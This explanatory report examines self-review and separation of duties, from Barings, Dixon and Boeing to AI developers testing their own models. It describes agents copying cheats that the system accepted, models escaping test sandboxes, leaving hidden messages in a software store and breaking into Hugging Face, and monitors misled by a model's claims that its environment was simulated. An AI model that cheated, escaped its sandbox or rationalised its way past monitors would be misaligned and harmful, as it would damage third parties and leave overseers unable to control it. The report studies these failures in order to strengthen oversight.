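Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When the team chat contained a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, cheating reached 30% after three more rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Vaid arranged the warnings, so these results don't show how often agents would warn each other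 unprompted.

Agents on the same team therefore can't reliably oversee one another, at least when they can see which shortcuts the system rewards. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. An operator could also keep rejected work out of the shared record, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops the shortcuts from spreading.

Starting afresh also seems to help here. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively.

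These experiments used one kind of task with one kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show how easily a cheat can spread, but not how often one appears in ordinary use.

### People who approve work they ordered

A person who orders work from an agent is only partly independent of that work. They didn't write the code or the reply, but they wrote the instructions, want the result and may have promised it to someone. The studies of human self-review suggest that they will miss errors that follow from their own mistaken beliefs.

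Direct evidence on AI work is limited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before anyone adds them. The average developer went from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

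Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

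Almost all of the decline was in reviews with written comments. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that the reviewer read the change carefully, though they may have. By the end, nearly a third of the pull requests had no human review, so the developer who ordered the change may have been the only person to look at it, if anyone did.

The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing human reviewers, or the human reviews had never caught much. The harm may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes, undiscovered bugs and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company that was unusually well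 suited to AI.

Other research suggests that people do rely on AI too much. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, professionals who used AI performed worse on tasks beyond what the model could do well. Older research on automation, which He and colleagues also cite, warns that people rely on machines too heavily when they can't keep up with what they supervise. Neither finding shows how much having ordered the work affects a person's review of it. Researchers could measure that by planting faults in an agent's work and comparing how many are found by the person who ordered it and how many by a colleague.

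### GitHub's rule on who may approve

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review changes to it, has built a form of separation of duties into its coding agent, Copilot. A team can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request, which is a proposed change, into the main program. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, someone who asks Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. While the agent was in preview, the person who asked for the change couldn't approve it at all.

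The rule treats the person who ordered the work much like its author, which fits the research on self-review. It guarantees a second approval but not a careful review, and approvals without comment were common at the company that He and colleagues studied. It also applies only where a team requires approvals. A lone developer would have to drop the requirement or find an outside reviewer.

GitHub has made some of its other safeguards optional. When Copilot changes a program, automated jobs that may have access to passwords don't run until a person allows them, but administrators have been able to turn that step off since March 2026 (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In September, GitHub introduced a setting that lets Copilot's own approval count towards the number of approvals required (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*,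 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files.

The September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it may, a team that requires one approval could merge a change that one developer ordered and no other person read. Copilot's review would then be prone to both self-preference and shared errors, so a team that turns the setting on should still require human approval for anything Copilot wrote.

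## Case reports outside AI: Barings, Dixon and Boeing

A rule about who may approve work can weaken over years of deadlines and staff shortages, and few experiments last long enough to observe this. After a large failure, official investigators can trace how the rule weakened, because they can obtain internal memos and question the people who wrote them.

At Barings, a British merchant bank, internal auditors warned that one man in Singapore both traded and kept the records of his trades. A manager promised to take some of those duties away from him, but nobody did. In Dixon, Illinois, outside accountants audited the city's books every year while its comptroller stole more than $53 million. At Boeing, employees who checked the 737 MAX on the US regulator's behalf knew about dangers they didn't report to the regulator. In all three cases, the substitute checks relied heavily on information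 from the people under review.

### Barings: a trader who settled his own trades

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. He also ran its back office, which confirmed trades, paid for them and reconciled the company's records with the exchange's, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the official British inquiry.

Barings allowed Leeson to trade for clients and to do "switching", which meant buying futures on Japan's Nikkei share index at one exchange and selling the same amount at another where the price was slightly higher. The two positions offset each other, so the bank should lose little if share prices move. Leeson instead made large one-way bets and hid them in an account numbered 88888, supposedly for correcting errors. He traded between this account and the switching accounts, then had his settlement staff alter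 the recorded prices so that the switching accounts showed a profit and 88888 took the loss. He could order this because he also ran the back office, where another trader would have needed an accomplice.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million loss |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million loss |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million loss |

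Barings had many other controls on paper. It had internal and outside auditors, Leeson had supervisors in more than one city, and the London head office supplied most of his cash.

In August 1994, the internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" and a significant risk that the general manager could override controls, according to passages quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). They recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up all four duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all of them.

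The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but senior managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, reported from a confidential document prepared for the bank's administrators that Barings later asked an executive to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, and he declined. No senior manager in London checked whether anyone had acted on the audit, so the main compensating control was a promise. Managers there could have tested it by asking who had signed the latest bank reconciliation.

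London's control over the cash was no better. A trader who holds futures must deposit money, called margin, with the exchange and add more as the position loses value, so Leeson's losses forced him to keep asking London for money. London sent it with no independent check on the requests, as Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

Staff in London noticed that Leeson's office usually asked for a round sum, divided equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. This was odd because real positions would almost never require equal amounts day after day. In February 1995, a settlements clerk from London discovered that the Singapore office worked out the total first and then invented figures that added up to it. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, had distrusted the numbers but told the inquiry that he had blamed poor bookkeeping.

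London could have calculated the margin itself using the exchange's method and found that Leeson was asking for far more than his reported positions required. It also had some data on account 88888. Leeson had arranged for the account to be left out of the daily reports, but it remained in another file that his office sent to London, which nobody analysed. The amount London could not match to any known position grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million in February 1995. When managers finally ordered a full reconciliation, they gave the job to Jones and Leeson.

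Other checks also relied on Leeson for answers. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange wrote to ask about a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, and Jones let Leeson draft the reply. The outside auditors queried a missing payment, and Leeson's office showed them a forged confirmation. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reports that when Hawes travelled to Singapore to question Leeson in October 1994, Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London.

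Having several supervisors may have made things worse, because each could assume that another was watching. Jones and the regional manager, James Bax, told the inquiry that they did not feel responsible for Leeson's operations. Leeson's superior in London and the head of trading in Tokyo each thought the other oversaw him day to day.

The supervisors also had little wish to find a problem. Leeson appeared to earn almost half of the bank's 1994 profits from a strategy that should have been low-risk and that better-funded rivals could have copied. According to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, inspectors appointed by Singapore's government accused Bax and the chief executive, Peter Norris, of playing down the missing payment and discouraging an independent investigation, which both men denied.

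Hawes eventually returned to Singapore in February 1995 because of questions from the auditors and the exchange. Leeson fled on 23 February, and managers found the secret account within hours. He had been away before without anyone finding it. In January, the exchange had complained that nobody at Barings could explain the account in his absence. Leave is therefore of little use as a control unless the replacement examines the work and insists on answers.

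By then it was too late to save the bank. Barings had capital of about £350 million, and its losses reached £927 million after its administrators closed all the positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The bank might have survived the losses it had made by December 1994, so carrying out the August recommendations promptly could have saved it. A quarter of the losses came on a single day, so a monthly review would have been too slow at that stage. It would also be too slow for an AI agent that can make thousands of payments in an hour.

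The Dutch company ING bought Barings for £1 and removed 21 senior executives. The inquiry told banks to separate duties clearly and make sure top managers and audit committees resolve known weaknesses quickly. It also advised the Bank of England to meet the chairs of large banks' audit committees, which would let internal auditors' warnings bypass the managers who had ignored them. An accountants' tribunal reprimanded Jones in 2002, and he had to pay £5,000 in costs, according to Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002).

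### Dixon: annual audits of the comptroller's own books

Rita Crundwell was the comptroller of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people. She kept the city's accounts, moved money between its bank accounts and handled the statements. She stole from the city from 1991 until her arrest in April 2012 and spent much of the money on breeding horses, the Las Vegas Sun reported. In her guilty plea, she admitted stealing more than $53 million, or about $2.5 million a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012).

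According to federal prosecutors, Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that nobody else at city hall knew about. They said she wrote false invoices that appeared to come from the state of Illinois for public works, then paid them with city cheques, which she deposited in the secret account.

Dixon's main substitutes for separate duties were a part-time elected council that supervised its finances and an annual audit by outside accountants. Both relied on information from Crundwell. When the city ran short of money, she told the council that the state was late in paying the city's share of taxes. The auditors checked the city's books against fake state invoices that she had written, so the two matched. If they had asked the state to confirm a few of the largest payments, they would have learned that it had never sent the invoices.

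There was also evidence outside the books. Dixon had trouble paying its bills throughout the thefts (Northern Public Radio, 2013). Comparing its finances with those of similar towns might have raised questions even if nobody suspected Crundwell. However, she blamed late payments from the state, which was plausible because some payments really were late.

Kathe Swanson, the city clerk, found the account in the autumn of 2011 while covering for Crundwell, who was on extended leave. Swanson asked the bank for statements for all of the city's accounts, and one was for an account she had never seen. She told the mayor, who called the FBI, and agents investigated for several months before making an arrest.

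Having a colleague take over someone's work exposed the fraud here, and fraud surveys associate this control with earlier discovery. But Crundwell had often been away at horse shows before without anyone discovering it. Swanson found it because she asked the bank for every account, not just the ones Crundwell had told the city about. Someone covering for the operator of an AI agent could likewise ask the cloud provider and the payment company for a complete list of accounts, access keys and running agents, since a list from the operator would omit anything the operator wanted to hide.

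In February 2013, a judge sentenced Crundwell to 19 years and 7 months in prison and ordered her to repay $53.7 million. By then, the sale of her horses, homes and other property had raised only about $10 million. The city also sued its auditors, as CPA Practice Advisor's *City comptroller gets 19-year sentence for fraud; CPA auditors being sued* (2013) reported. Later that year, two accounting firms and the city's bank agreed to pay the city a total of $40 million. Dixon has since adopted a system of government with a professional city manager, a full-time official who supervises its finances.

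### Boeing: employees who certified their employer's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner sold in the United States, has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking for decades. It has too few engineers to examine every part of every design, and the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. Under the arrangement Boeing has had since 2009, about 1,500 of its employees could decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met safety rules. Boeing paid and managed them. Of the three cases, this one is most like an AI developer evaluating its own model, because the overlap was deliberate, legal and largely a response to scarce expertise.

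The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. False readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Several controls were supposed to compensate for Boeing's role. The FAA decided which tasks to delegate, could keep the riskiest for itself, and had an office dedicated to overseeing Boeing. Boeing's representatives had a duty to put the FAA's interests first when acting for the agency, and FAA rules required Boeing to protect them from pressure.

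The FAA gradually gave up much of its direct role. By late 2016, it had delegated about nine in ten of the plans for showing that the MAX met the rules. During development, Boeing also increased how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, so that the software could also work at low speeds.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing this change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements for airline pilots told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see the whole risk. An outside assessor of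 an AI model could have the same problem if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools after the assessment.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the most detailed account in September 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the regulator. In 2015, another such employee rightly asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble for MCAS, but the question stayed inside the company.

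The committee also obtained the results of a November 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These perceptions don't show how many technical decisions changed as a result. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to hurry and to limit the changes pilots would notice. It was losing orders to a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

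None of these controls exposed the problem before the first crash. After it, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. By then the FAA had a fair idea of the danger and the power to act, so better information from Boeing's employees would not have been enough by itself to prevent it.

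In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. One of the two was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts for the agency and to give these employees advisers from its own staff. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with these employees' work and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had requested reported that Boeing's reorganisation had left less opportunity for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. An AI developer whose release managers set its safety testers' pay would have the same weakness, even if it had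 a written policy on independence.

The FAA also took back some of the work. In 2019, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. The FAA then limited production and sent more inspectors to the factory. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue certificates again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

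This arrangement gives the FAA a useful comparison between its own findings and Boeing's, since aircraft from the same factory should have about the same number of faults each week. If Boeing's inspectors consistently found fewer faults than the FAA's, the FAA would have reason to suspect them of leniency. The comparison would be stronger if the FAA chose its weeks at random and gave no notice.

### A fault found before it caused harm

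Before the MAX returned to service, a substitute check caught a problem in time to fix it. In June 2019, while Boeing was revising MCAS, FAA pilots flew their own tests in a Boeing simulator. They found that a fault in one flight computer could push the nose down and that a pilot might take too long to recover. Boeing changed the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers would check each other. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020, so the fix was in place before the MAX carried passengers again.

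The FAA's pilots produced their own evidence, which the auditors in Singapore and Dixon had not done. They also had the power to stop the aircraft from flying. But they tested it after two crashes, under intense public scrutiny and with no fixed date for its return to service. The case shows that independent testing can catch what a manufacturer has missed, but not that a regulator would test as thoroughly in an ordinary year.

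### How failures become case reports

Investigators wrote these reports because something had gone badly wrong. If Barings had taken the four duties away from Leeson in August 1994, it might have discovered a large loss, dismissed him and survived. There would then have been no parliamentary statement and far less published about the case. Companies that follow their auditors' advice and avoid a loss altogether leave almost no public record.

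A detailed case can still show a particular way that a control can fail. Dixon shows that annual outside audits may never expose a large theft. Barings shows that managers can accept an auditor's recommendation and then do nothing. Neither case shows how often these failures happen.

Someone who reads only about collapses can't tell whether letting the same person trade and settle makes a collapse more likely. Suppose 1,000 offices merge the two jobs and 1,000 separate them, and five offices in the first group and one in the second collapse. Merging the jobs has made a collapse five times as likely, and five of the six collapses involve merged jobs. Now suppose 5,000 offices merge the jobs, 1,000 separate them, and one office in every 1,000 collapses in each group. Merging the jobs makes no difference to the risk, but five of the six collapses still involve merged jobs.

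Leeson's double role at Barings was not unusual. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003), an English judge in a lawsuit over the 1992 and 1993 audits found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person in charge of both trading and settlement, and that this added very little to the risk of unauthorised trading. Most of those brokers presumably never suffered a fraud like Leeson's. Clarke, by contrast, had told Parliament that the auditors' favourable opinion of the 1994 controls was hard to reconcile with the lack of separate duties.

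The two views are partly compatible because they concern different years. By the end of 1994, Leeson was trading on a much larger scale and the internal auditors had given their warning. The judge, too, put much of the blame on management, and cut the damages by 50% to 80%, depending on the period, for the company's own failings. The company had claimed more than £1 billion from its external auditors and won just over £1.5 million, according to 7KBW's *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003).

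The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft throughout the decades in which American air travel became extremely safe, and a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective overall. The 737 MAX crashes don't refute that conclusion, but delegation could work well overall and still be unsafe for a new and poorly understood piece of software.

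Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators search the files for signs of a problem they already know about. They rarely count similar warnings that weren't followed by a problem, such as audit reports that criticised a concentration of powers in an office where nobody was stealing. An AI company could collect these figures by recording every warning its reviewers raise, whether anyone acted on it, and what happened afterwards.

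## AI developers' records: how companies check models they built themselves

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models had broken into another organisation's computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which are hacking exercises that developers use to assess how dangerous a model could be. The companies that ordered these tests were also responsible for noticing if anything went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long accounts of what they noticed and when.

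OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to discover incidents involving their own models. A team at OpenAI saw early signs in late May, but the company didn't realise until 20 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that one of its own incidents had gone unnoticed since January. Both companies had monitoring software and specialist safety staff, but Anthropic mostly checked its tests after they had run, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert.

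### Who tests a model and who decides on its release

Developers test a model during training and again before release. Some tests measure the model's abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Developers also test for misalignment, a tendency to act in ways they did not intend, such as cheating on a task that is too hard.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from several teams assesses the capabilities and safeguards of frontier models and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The April 2025 version of the company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, gives the chief executive or a delegate the final decision on release and allows the board committee to reverse it.

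Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for an internal review before launching a model that has reached a specified level of dangerous capability. Anthropic runs many tests itself and uses outside firms to build and help run others. These arrangements can separate the people who test a model from those who approve it, but accountants would still call it self-review if both groups work for the developer.

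Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5 made during training. The first was trained on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

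In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake caused by imperfect information. In a later experiment, researchers took the model from midway through training and gave it more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, its tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

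Nobody appears to have hidden the test results. The tests were not precise enough to show whether the difference mattered, and the company then gave weight to its staff's clear preference for one version. An outside reviewer with the same results might have made the same choice, but would have had less reason to care how pleasant the model was to use.

### What system cards and risk reports disclose

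Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models and describe their capabilities, safeguards and known faults. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess dangers such as misaligned models and the automation of AI research. Its August 2026 report has a redacted public version and a fuller private one.

A system card can disclose troubling behaviour and still miss a serious problem. Anthropic had already reported that one model persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business, and that another searched a computer for users' passwords and keys. But its tests before release did not reveal behaviour as serious as the break-ins. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such tests.

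The developer also decides what to publish. OpenAI's technical report dates many of the models' actions to the minute, but OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what the company had not disclosed. Outside reviews can fill some of these gaps, though Anthropic had the right to veto one of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this right and reported that Anthropic had removed nothing.

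### What OpenAI noticed and when

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet. The models could download software from an internal store, and they found ways to use that store to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The table combines the technical report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

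| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the software store | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw message activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | An alert led responders to the test and the messages. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
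| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store | After another alert, security staff took the store offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up new messages | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the intrusion |

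Hugging Face had therefore detected the intrusion and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI learned this almost eight weeks after the internal team's observation. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, early enough for OpenAI to have prevented it.

OpenAI's detective controls worked to the extent that people and software noticed something odd. But in early July, the leaders responsible for the security response did not know about the message system or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, repaired it and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

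The June alert may have been less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. Still, they had traced the activity to models using a software store as a message board, which the test did not allow.

### Thresholds and the duty to stop

OpenAI's monitors now check the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most serious alerts call in staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

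This rule is better than asking staff whether an alert is serious enough to justify stopping. Someone who wants a test to finish can usually think of a harmless explanation, but proving it in half an hour is harder. If the rule had applied in June, staff would have had to explain why models were exchanging messages in a test where they were meant to work alone.

The rule could still weaken if false alarms become common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a problem with the company's training environments, the tasks on which it trains models. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, including ones where a model could earn rewards by cheating, and people then decided whether each flag was valid. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so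 those faulty environments stayed in use longer.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It asked the people who had built them to test and repair them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. As a further safeguard, someone other than the original reviewer could recheck a random sample of dismissed flags, since a hurried reviewer is most likely to get these decisions wrong.

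Thresholds that trigger action by the whole company are harder to apply, because deciding whether a model has crossed one can take weeks of analysis. Anthropic's risk report uses an early-warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. A developer can't easily move a threshold unnoticed if it sets the threshold in advance, but it can still interpret the evidence in its own favour if it also decides whether its own model has crossed it.

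### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests and stopped them the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

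The earlier search had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Its staff then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for possible internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

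Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but with so few, a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also knew what those four looked like when they designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find. A model reviewing transcripts from models in its own family could share some of the blind spots that caused the behaviour.

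All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company knew it was open, though each could have checked. This resembles what happened at Barings, where Leeson's supervisors each thought someone else was watching him. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to have a monitor watch the model and end any run that goes beyond the permitted targets.

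Most of Anthropic's earlier security work had concentrated on uses of its models other than testing. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. The tests also ran without the safeguards that ship with released models, because the aim was to measure what the models could do without them. The people looking for dangerous behaviour were therefore running some of the company's riskiest systems with less supervision than an ordinary customer would have had. A testing team outside the product line is useful for judging a product, but the team also needs oversight.

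Meta's incident had a similar cause. A testing partner's error gave Meta's model unintended internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called it the third such case in recent weeks. A partner's mistake can explain how a model got online, but not what it did there or why the developer didn't notice sooner.

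### How Anthropic changed its conclusion about itself

In July, Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had often described their surroundings as a simulation, so the company accepted that they had attacked real systems by mistake. It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from three cases but thought they fit a pattern of newer models behaving better.

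By September, it had withdrawn much of this. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the newest model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs. The original stop, which the July account had presented as encouraging, was probably luck.

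The researchers also showed pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. These were much more likely than the copy that had worked on the task to recognise a real system. Khullar and colleagues found a similar difference when models reviewed their own code in a new conversation.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The new explanation is more credible than the July one because it is less flattering and rests on experiments. But Anthropic still made the assessment itself, and METR had not yet produced findings from its separate investigation.

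Anthropic says its first analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. That may be the whole explanation, though a company also has reason to prefer an account in which the equipment was at fault. Developers could avoid the problem by publishing the facts quickly and leaving the cause open until someone has tested the competing explanations.

### Testing the monitors on incidents nobody had caught

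Anthropic also ran several of its existing monitors on the records of three incidents. None of them had been active during the tests. The table shows how each would have performed.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that approves a coding agent's actions one at a time | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
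| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The customer filters did best, but they react to hacking in general and would have blocked the exercise as soon as they processed the instructions. A company therefore can't use them to supervise a test of how well a model hacks.

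The monitor that read transcripts afterwards, which was based on another Claude model, did worst on the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

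This is much like the primed double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed in a hospital, where one nurse told the other what to expect. Written reasoning is still useful, since a monitor probably caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had described the harm. It would be sensible to have one monitor judge only the actions, have another read the reasoning as well, and send any disagreement to a person.

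Anthropic has since built monitors that block suspicious actions, end the task and alert someone, and it reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Both companies made these changes after learning what had happened, so the results don't show how well the monitors would detect a new kind of misbehaviour. In a fairer test, people who did not design the monitors would invent new incidents, and the companies would count how many the monitors catch.

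### Internal audit

Warnings were failing to reach OpenAI's leaders, and better monitors would not have revealed this. Internal audit's job is to find that sort of weakness, and it reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Anthropic's "alignment auditing" is different because it tests models.

Schuett bases his case for internal audit at frontier developers on the commonly used Three Lines Model. The teams that build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second line, specialists in areas such as security and compliance, advises those teams and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

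He expects three benefits. Auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the remaining risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. The contact point could matter as much as the audits, since an engineer who has seen something worrying may not want to report it to the manager who ordered the test.

Schuett also names three limitations. Internal audit slows work, which is a disadvantage for companies that compete on speed. Senior managers can capture it, for instance if they control the auditors' budget or careers. It also depends on individual auditors being able to recognise a practice that doesn't work, which is difficult in a field where few practices have a long record. An auditor who can't do this could make matters worse by giving the board false confidence.

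Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. These studies mostly show an association. In Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue's Canadian study, the link with smaller fraud losses did not hold after they accounted for other controls. The argument for internal audit at AI developers therefore depends more on the gap it would fill than on proof that it reduces harm.

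*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper by Gomez and colleagues, compares what an internal audit department could examine. The ratings below are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| What auditors examine | Examples | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of safeguards | Quickly | High | High |
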